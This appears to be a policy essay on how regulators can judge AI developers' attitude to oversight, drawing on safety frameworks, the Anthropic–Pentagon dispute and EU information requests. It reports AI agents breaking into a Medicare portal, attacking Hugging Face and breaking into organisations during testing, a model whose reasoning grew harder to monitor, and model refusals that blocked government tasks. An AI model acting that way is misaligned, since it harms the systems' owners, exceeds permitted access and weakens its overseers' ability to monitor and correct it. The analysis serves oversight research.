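Bot Mutiny, summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the Leading the Future network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this violates federal election disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. Even if the watchdog is right, the violation would involve a political committee and an election regulator, so it would be weak evidence of how any developer treats the officials who supervise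 its models.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, signed the EU's Code and let outside researchers interview its staff. It has also spent much of 2026 fighting the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars military contractors from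 using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a court of appeals in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of the contract term, not because Anthropic supports AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

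On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court was apparently still considering the request on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

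In the original dispute, the Pentagon was Anthropic's customer. A supplier that refuses a customer's terms is not defying a regulator, even if the customer is the government. The dispute became relevant to Anthropic's posture toward regulators when the Pentagon used its legal powers and Anthropic contested them. Anthropic argued in court that the designation was arbitrary, not allowed by law and unconstitutional. Resistance seems the right label because Anthropic was objecting to how an authority used its power.

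Anthropic sought limits on the military's use of Claude openly, in a contract, and the Pentagon was free to buy another model. A dismissive company would have been more likely to accept the contract and quietly ignore the parts it disliked. A critic could still call Anthropic dismissive, because a private company was trying to decide what the armed forces of an elected government could do with a tool they had paid for. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary, and he thought the president and the secretary should balance the risks.

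Anthropic may also have had business reasons. Some of its staff and customers presumably chose the company because of its reputation for caution, and it might have lost them by giving in. But the label it received for refusing has lost it military business and could scare away contractors.

Yet Anthropic gave the same government early notice of the weaknesses in cryptography while still fighting that case. A company can evidently fight one part of a government while cooperating with another, so the lawsuits or the cryptography disclosure alone would give a misleading picture of how Anthropic deals with Washington.

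### The breach of the Medicare portal

Disengagement is harder to document because it consists largely of inaction. The AI Office's formal requests for information are only a few months old, and there appears to be no public case of a frontier developer ignoring one. A security breach in Australia is the closest well-documented example of a developer leaving a government uninformed.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public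 health insurance scheme.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

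Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the company had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). An inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. Both sides said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's personal medical records.

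The delay of nearly three months had two parts, and they suggest different things about OpenAI:

- For up to 54 days, from 19 June to 12 August, OpenAI may not have known about the breach. A company cannot report what it has not noticed, so this part looks like a failure of monitoring.
- For at least 29 days, from 12 August to 10 September, its security team knew and Services Australia did not.

The second part is better evidence of the developer's posture. Twenty-nine days is slow compared with the EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches or SB 53's usual 15 days, though neither deadline clearly applied to a break-in at an Australian statistics portal.

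The choice of address also suggests disengagement. Security researchers routinely use such inboxes to report software flaws, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had broken into a government computer. Nobody at the company seems to have thought this warranted phoning a senior official. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing, 12 days after the email.

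Disengaged companies don't usually report themselves, but OpenAI found the incident in its own records, described the flaw, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Its team may have needed August to work out which of a very large number of runs had touched real systems and what they had done there. Someone may then have followed the usual procedure for reporting a flaw without realizing that the case was unusual. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, so OpenAI had no obvious AI regulator to contact there.

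OpenAI's public account of the incident left out something it had told Services Australia. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted on 24 September that Albanese accused the agent of writing files to an internal server, while OpenAI's published account mentioned only health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI's security team had told Services Australia by email that the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. Journalists later obtained the email, which supports Albanese at least in part.

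The strongest evidence for an organisational failure comes from the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after the threat was over and somebody had alerted the FBI. OpenAI had no reason to want to learn of the attack late. It seems to have been poor at watching its own agents, which resembles Kagan and Scholz's organisational incompetent more than any of the five postures.

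But incompetence can also result from a choice, because managers decide how much to spend on monitoring, and a company that never looks for problems will rarely have any to report. Over time, it should become easier to distinguish incompetence from disregard for the regulator. An incompetent company that takes the regulator seriously should improve once someone points out the problem, and OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring. If another government has to wait a month in 2027 for an email sent to a general inbox, poor organisation will be a much weaker excuse.

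### Late and missing safety reports

Companies have also published safety documents late or not at all. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish the document within three months. It missed the deadline in May without a public explanation. In July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It published both the report and a finished framework in August.

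xAI missed its own deadline and gave no reason, which makes it look disengaged. But it was young and growing very fast, and it may not have had enough people to write the documents. It also signed the Code's safety chapter the same summer, which it would have had little reason to do if it had stopped caring about regulators. No law required either document at the time, so the episode is better evidence of how xAI treats promises than of how it treats legal duties.

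### Which models count

The most useful evidence of game playing comes from disputes over whether a rule covered a particular release. Three such disputes have become public, and in each the company involved offered a defense.

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it called the model experimental. It published safety documentation about three weeks later, by which time anybody could use the model for free. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them, and it had said at the time that full documentation would follow when the model became generally available. The label "experimental" is useful because developers need to try out unfinished models, but it is less convincing for a product that millions of people can use.

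In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card. OpenAI had stronger models at the time, so this explanation was reasonable. But GPT-4.1 was better at programming than the model it replaced, and OpenAI alone decided what counted as a frontier model.

The third dispute involved an enacted law, SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classified the model as high risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's safety framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level, in case the model acted against its developer's wishes. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it thought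 this one could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

The same company later faced the complaint Forlini reported about missing risk assessments. There appears to be no public ruling on either complaint, so both remain allegations.

Chief Justice Barwick defended the use of loopholes by blaming parliament for bad drafting. That defence does not help OpenAI much, because OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence itself. A developer also gains from vague wording when the law holds it to its own framework. Still, OpenAI may have written the sentence carelessly. It would have been playing games if, for example, it adopted the narrow reading because the safeguards would have delayed the release. An email showing that OpenAI had always read the sentence narrowly would suggest an honest disagreement.

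Numerical thresholds look less ambiguous, but they also leave room for argument. Engineers commonly estimate the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying six by its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. Suppose that Tarn, the fictional developer, trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

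6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

This is 10% below the 10²⁵ operations at which European law presumes systemic risk. With 17 trillion tokens the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁵, and Tarn would have to notify the Commission.

Tarn could stop at 15 trillion tokens because it had run out of good data, and nobody could object. It could also stop there to avoid the extra duties, which would be lawful and might be what legislators wanted. If it trained on the remaining two trillion tokens a month later and called that a separate project, it would be game playing. If it used all 17 trillion and told the Commission it had used 15, it would be lying.

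All four cases look the same from outside. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups warn that the most demanding European duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. No developer appears to have been caught manipulating the threshold, but officials without that capacity would probably not catch one.

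### Doubting the danger and dismissing the regulator

Companies that doubt AI could cause a catastrophe may be dismissive of the officials who regulate it. A manager who thinks a rule protects nobody has one less reason to follow it and may think less of the people who wrote it.

Concern about AI risk and cooperation with regulators do not always go together. Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, yet xAI missed its safety deadline and sued two states. Altman was one of several AI executives who asked the United Nations to regulate their technology in the same week that Albanese complained to him about the Medicare breach. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has publicly doubted the talk of existential risk, yet Mistral signed the whole Code. These examples are too few to settle how the two attitudes are related in general.

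One attitude is a belief about what AI might do, and the other is a view of whether officials have the right to give orders. Parker and Nielsen asked Australian businesses about their sense of duty to obey the law, and a developer that doubts catastrophic risk could still have that sense of duty. It might think the required tests for biological weapons are pointless but still run them all and send in accurate results on time.

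Fear of AI can make a company more dismissive of regulators. If its founders believe they understand the danger better than any official, and expect disaster if a less careful rival gets ahead, they may see an official who delays their next model as an obstacle to safety.

Developers save money by skipping tests they consider unnecessary, so some of their doubts about catastrophe are probably convenient. Officials cannot easily tell sincere sceptics from opportunistic ones, but they may not need to, because both are more likely to neglect dangers that no rule mentions. Officials dealing with a sceptical developer could therefore spend less time checking whether its reports are on time and more time finding out which tests it runs voluntarily.

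## Whether stated safety commitments reveal posture

Most leading AI developers have promised in public to test their models for severe dangers. An official might take such a promise as evidence of the posture of commitment, reasoning like this:

1. A company that shares the regulator's aims will make safety promises.
2. A company that does not share those aims will not make them.
3. Tarn has made safety promises, so Tarn shares the regulator's aims.

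A developer's safety promises do not show that it is committed to safety, because uncommitted companies have plenty of reasons to make the same promises. Banks and hospitals prefer suppliers that sound careful, and many of the engineers a developer wants to hire prefer employers that do. Lawmakers may put off a strict law if the industry appears to be regulating itself. Once every competitor has published a safety framework, a company without one attracts attention. Committed companies probably do make such promises as a rule, though a scrupulous one might refuse to promise a test it was not sure it could carry out.

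Even a correct conclusion about Tarn's attitude would be worth less than it sounds, since commitment predicted conduct only weakly among Australian taxpayers.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can hold the speaker to it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, Tarn has no reason to lie when it tells the AI Office which of its engineers can answer questions about a test. But a company that wants less supervision benefits from calling itself careful whether or not it is.

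A costly signal is an act that a firm without the claimed intention would find too expensive to imitate. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. He showed that employers could learn something from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people found the degree harder to get. The signal depends on this difference in cost, so employers learn nothing from an act that is equally worthwhile for everybody, however expensive it is.

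Suppose that delaying a new model for a month so that outsiders can test it would cost any developer $200 million in lost sales. A reputation for commitment to safety is worth $50 million, because customers worry less and officials ask fewer questions. An indifferent company would lose $150 million overall by delaying, so it releases the model on time. A committed company also cares about the harm that the tests might prevent. If it values that at $180 million, it comes out $30 million ahead and delays. Publishing a safety framework might cost either company only $2 million in staff time, so both would publish one.

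A delay no longer signals commitment if the reward for it is too large. If the reputation were worth $250 million, the indifferent company would gain $50 million by delaying, so it would delay too. When a regulator rewards a sign of commitment, as the EU does by promising more trust to companies that sign its Code, it gives uncommitted companies a reason to show the same sign. A delay can also cost less than it appears to. If Tarn's model isn't ready anyway, Tarn can announce that it is waiting for safety reasons and lose nothing.

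### A hundred imaginary developers

A calculation with invented figures shows how much difference this makes. Suppose 40 of 100 developers are committed, so an official who knows nothing else about a company should put the chance that it is committed at 40%. Suppose also that 95% of committed companies and 80% of the others would publish a safety framework, while 60% of committed companies and 10% of the others would perform some costly act, such as the month's delay.

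| What the company does | Committed companies (of 40) | Other companies (of 60) | Chance that a company doing it is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a framework | 38 | 48 | 38 ÷ 86 = 44% |
| Performs the costly act | 24 | 6 | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% |

The framework raises the official's estimate only from 40% to 44%, so it is weak evidence of commitment. The costly act doubles the estimate from 40% to 80%, but one in five of the companies that performed it would still not be committed.

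On the same figures, an official can also learn from what a company does not do. Two committed companies and 12 others would publish no framework, so a company without one has a 2 in 14 chance, or 14%, of being committed. The official would therefore learn much more from a missing framework than from a published one. Not performing the costly act is weaker evidence than a missing framework, because 16 committed companies would not perform it either. A company that does not perform it has a 16 in 70 chance, or 23%, of being committed.

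Five promises from one company, each as weak a piece of evidence as the framework, would together raise the estimate to about 61%, but only if they were independent, which they rarely would be. The same public affairs department may write all five, and a company that signs one declaration because its competitors did will probably sign the next for the same reason.

Nobody knows the true percentages for AI developers, though their record of kept and broken promises gives some idea. The 80% figure might be too high, in which case frameworks would be more informative than they appear here.

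### The White House and Seoul promises

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

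The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies had made essentially the same promises, so an official could not have predicted from the promises alone which companies would score high or low.

The companies did best on commitments that already served their interests. All 16 described what their models could do, which companies normally do to sell a product. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft.

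Some of those zeros may be undeserved. Wang and colleagues gave a point only for public evidence, and the companies had not promised to publish most of it. A company may have good reasons not to disclose its security measures. Other points were too easy to earn, because a company that made no audio or images received full marks for labelling them as artificial. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. They may have been more committed, or just had more staff to write reports. The researchers also could not tell whether any company had changed its behaviour because of its promises.

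The promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. Sixteen companies made it in Seoul in 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 only 12 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the 20 had not.

The Seoul text also committed companies not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an agreed threshold. Nine of the 12 published frameworks set out conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. A company could therefore publish a framework, as promised, but omit the conditions that might later require it to give up a product.

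When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its latest ratings in June 2026, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai had not published a framework, although both had promised in Seoul to do so. Mistral may have given one to the AI Office without publishing it, because the EU's Code doesn't always require signatories to publish theirs.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI. For the summer 2026 edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence came mostly from public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. On a scale that runs up to 4.3, the averages were:

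- Anthropic, 2.66
- OpenAI, 2.28
- Google DeepMind, 2.01
- Meta, 1.32
- Z.ai, 0.88
- Alibaba Cloud, 0.87
- xAI, 0.65
- DeepSeek, 0.47
- Mistral, 0.33.

These scores allow a rough test of whether signing the EU's Code of Practice goes with better safety work. The four listed companies that signed the whole Code (Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI) average 1.82, while the other five average 0.84. But Mistral came last and Meta, which refused to sign, came fourth, so an official who relied on signatures would have misjudged both companies, at least by the panel's standards.

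Even this rough test is partly circular, because five of the 37 indicators reward voluntary acts such as signing the Code, endorsing a public statement or answering the institute's own survey. The panel's opinions also affect the ratings, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its members are known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the ratings penalise companies that publish their models' weights, since its customers add their own safety controls. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' self-reports or easily distinguish a careless company from a secretive one.

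The Future of Life Institute compared some companies' statements with their actions and called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It based this on Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders' public statements differed from the companies' commercial behaviour and positions on legislation. For example, reviewers contrasted the public warnings of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, with the conduct of its parent company, which they considered "largely uncooperative on policy".

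Policies protecting employees who report problems can be compared more concretely with what companies do. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies. A company gives up almost nothing by adopting such a policy until an employee says something embarrassing, so outsiders cannot tell before then whether the company meant it.

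### Promises to stop

A promise to stop developing a dangerous model should be one of the biggest sacrifices a company can commit to, but the company gives up nothing until it has such a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came too close to a danger threshold.

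OpenAI's April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them. The Future of Life Institute criticises OpenAI for letting its leadership overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group.

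Anthropic made smaller changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy during 2025 and larger ones in February 2026, with version 3.0. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied one of its security standards to a model, it stopped requiring that standard to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0 replaced several binding promises with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic did not commit to following alone. Anthropic would also now consider a pause only under conditions that depend partly on its competitors. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

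A committed company could believe this. If Anthropic's competitors would have released an equally dangerous model a month later, a pause would have greatly harmed Anthropic and protected people for a month. Keeping the old promise might then have been principled but not very useful.

But Anthropic already had competitors when it wrote the first version of the policy in 2023, and anyone could have predicted that they would not all stop when it did. The promise was valuable to outsiders because it seemed to hold even if competitors kept going. One of the institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", since other developers can now point to it. The revision shows that the original promise was weaker evidence of what the company would do than it appeared in 2023, though it does not show that Anthropic was insincere then.

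Anthropic also added regular risk reports and outside review of them to its framework, which the same reviewers who criticised the retreat judged the most detailed of those published. Anthropic has to produce these reports every few months, whereas it might never have had to keep the promise to pause. An official could reasonably think that the company had replaced a dramatic promise with a more useful one, or that it had kept the paperwork and dropped the only commitment that could have stopped a model.

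In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of these offers depend on other leading companies in the United States and China stopping at the same time, on terms everyone can verify. The condition is not unreasonable, since countries negotiate arms control on similar terms. But no single company can fulfil it, so a developer with no wish to pause could safely make the same offer.

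### Anthropic's August risk report

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company disclosed a lot of new information it did not have to reveal, some of it alarming. For example, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen what a model is asked and what it writes. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary. Anthropic also raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low".

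This is a better candidate for a costly signal than a framework is. An indifferent company would have been tempted to fix the filters quietly, since nobody outside seems to have known about the gap. Mowshowitz thought well of the report, but only on the assumption that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst of what it knew.

METR later tested that assumption, but only on the speed of Anthropic's own research. The company had told the public that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It gave METR a longer, private version, and Brinsa (2026) describes how the two differed in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures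 that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The number two mattered because it was the basis of the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic would reach the threshold when it observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI was a plausible cause. A company with an acceleration of 1.97 and a threshold of 2 has an obvious reason to describe itself as below the threshold.

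In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, so it is hard to call false. One reading is that the company was playing games, choosing accurate words that gave readers more reassurance than its own researchers had, as the fictional developer Corvane did when it tested its model with a strict filter. Another is that somebody lost the doubt while shortening a complicated paragraph. The measurement was uncertain. In its separate assessment of the company in the autumn, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities had been growing since October 2025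 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

The way the discrepancy became public counts in Anthropic's favour. The company gave METR the private version and evidently let it publish the comparison, though it had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review. METR had already criticised Anthropic on the same subject in May, when its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the previous risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. Anthropic at least addressed that possibility in August.

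A promise of outside review is stronger when the company gives up more control over the result. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a favourable review under those terms would have been weak evidence, because readers would not have known whether Anthropic would have let an unfavourable one be published intact. METR's November reviews are better evidence because Anthropic's redaction rights over them are narrower.

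For comparison, Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This was in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Progress between August and November may account for much of the change. But American law punishes companies that mislead investors in such filings, so a company's lawyers are likely to insist on including doubts that the company might leave out of a document for the general public.

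Anthropic's promises about access also need checking against its actions. According to Martino Lena, it did not let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, test its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Anthropic may have had a good reason for not letting the institute test the model, and METR's staff were already working inside the company when Amodei made the promise. Still, someone who knew only about the promise would have thought Anthropic more open to governments than it was.

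### When the law enforces a framework

Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer that ignores its own safety framework, so making a promise in that framework carries more legal risk than it did in 2024.

This should make specific promises more informative. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70% of committed developers and 30% of the others would still promise a particular demanding test if a court could hold them to it. If 40 of 100 companies were committed, 28 committed and 18 uncommitted companies would make the promise. A company that made it would then have a 61% chance of being committed, compared with 44% for a company that published a framework, as almost all do. But SB 53's penalties are so small that they probably affect a large developer's decisions much less than this example assumes.

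The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Tarn's lawyers might replace "we will test every model for two weeks" with "we will test models for an appropriate period". They would advise this whether or not Tarn's managers were committed to the testing, because even a committed company can miss a deadline and be sued for it. Vague wording is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith, though it still makes the framework worse. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that the published frameworks still rarely set numerical thresholds.

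Legal caution does not explain every retreat. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, so legal caution fits that timing better. But by then Anthropic had a separate document for complying with the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, much as OpenAI does with its Preparedness Framework. If other companies do the same, officials will be able to enforce the modest promises while the more demanding ones remain voluntary.

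Removing a promise may reduce a company's legal risk less than its lawyers hope. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States through negligence law, under which a court asks whether a company took reasonable care. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat's owner had failed to do so because the boat had no working radio receiver. Hardly any other tugboats carried one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. A court could similarly decide that a developer should have run a cheap, well-known safety test, whatever its framework said. Kierans and colleagues also think good documentation would help careful developers defend themselves. If they are right, a developer has a selfish reason to document its safety work, which makes the documents weaker evidence of its attitude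 toward regulators.

Signatories to the EU's Code have less room to scale back their promises, though Martino Lena notes that a company can comply with the Code while disclosing little.

### Broken, revised and ritual promises

Suppose Tarn has promised to test every new model for two weeks before release, then learns that a competitor is about to launch a similar product.

If Tarn tests its model for three days, releases it and says nothing, it has broken its promise. This is evidence of a dismissive posture if managers knew about the promise and ignored it, but they may have forgotten it or misunderstood their own schedule. Anthropic's classifier gap shows that a company can fall short of its safety plans for months without knowing. Its response after finding out is usually better evidence of its posture than the failure itself. xAI missed its own deadline for a finished framework in 2025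 and gave no public reason, while Anthropic described its gap in a public report.

Alternatively, Tarn might publish a new version of its framework that requires only three days of testing, and explain that its competitors test no longer than that. Outsiders can then dispute the explanation. A company may have good reasons for a change like this, because it wrote its early promises before anyone knew which tests worked. All 12 of the frameworks that METR compared allow for updates. Officials who treated every revision as a betrayal would encourage companies to keep useless tests or to change their practice without admitting it.

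The timing of a revision can help show why it was made. If Tarn shortens the test in a quiet month and gives notice, the change probably reflects what its engineers have learned. But its public explanation deserves much less weight if it shortens the test a week before a launch that would otherwise have been late, because it has then kept its promise only by rewriting it. The timing of Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025 weakens the company's explanation in the same way, although Anthropic may simply have discovered what the standard required when applying it.

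OpenAI has since made a promise that outsiders may be able to check in the same way. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway and said that it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. If its next model is even harder to monitor, OpenAI will have to delay a valuable product, break its promise or explain why it has changed its limit.

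Tarn could also run the test for the full two weeks, file the results without anyone in charge of the launch reading them, and launch on the date it had already chosen. It would then have kept its promise as a ritual. This is the hardest failure to detect, because every document is in order. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found that formal compliance procedures had allowed people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge about safety.

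Officials can learn something from how a company designs a test, particularly when the result could count against it. When OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, the model sometimes refused a dangerous task. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Counting them as failures would have made the model look less capable and therefore safer. OpenAI's choice could oblige it to add safeguards that it might not need, and a company testing only for appearances would have had little reason to make that choice.

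## How a regulator could classify a developer

No regulator appears to have published a method for working out an AI developer's posture. Unlike outsiders, officials can ask questions that a company must answer by law and then see how it behaves. The EU's AI Office began doing this in August 2026.

### The AI Office's first questions

Mätzler dates the first formal requests to Monday 24 August. This is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies.

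Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv what the Office wanted to know. It asked the 30 or so companies how they follow European copyright rules. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models:

- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
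- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

A developer's answer about theft will mostly show whether it has good security engineers. Its answer about evaluators is better evidence of its posture, and officials can check it by asking the evaluators. If the developer claims to have given them full access for six weeks, but they remember four days on a slow connection, the Office has learned something about the developer's posture that it could not have learned from a safety framework.

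The question about outside recommendations may be the most useful of the four. Officials could then ask for every recommendation the company rejected, with its reasons. A company that rejected a few and can explain why has probably thought about the advice. If a company rejected nothing, it may have been unusually willing to accept advice, or it may have asked its advisers only easy questions.

A regulator can also learn from a company's failure to answer. Virkkunen said the copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions. Such behaviour suggests disengagement, though a small firm may not have realised that the Act applied to it, and some lawyers advise clients never to answer informally. A formal request rules out most of these explanations. If a company ignores it, the Commission can send another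 and then fine the company for not replying.

The Office did not question every developer of advanced models, because it was already in close dialogue with some of them. The European Commission says it had held technical discussions with developers since 2025, before it could compel anyone to take part. Skipping the companies it already talks to saves the Office time, but a company that talks willingly with officials may behave differently when they demand a document it would rather withhold. The Office does not yet know how the companies it skipped would respond to such a demand.

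### Questions about the summer's incidents

In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, and to Anthropic, whose model had broken into three organisations during testing. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to press reports that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

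Uuk writes that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, what the companies had changed, where the EU was affected, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January.

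A company that hands over documents before it has to is usually cooperating. But OpenAI and Anthropic could have chosen harmless documents, hoping to avoid a formal request, which would be game playing. Or the AI Office may never have told them clearly what it needed. Officials can compare the first documents with the later replies. If the replies contain important facts that the companies already knew in the summer, the first set was selective. If they contain mostly new analysis, the companies probably needed more time.

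A company that searches harder for incidents will find more of them, so officials need to know what each company counts as an incident and how hard it searched before they compare totals.

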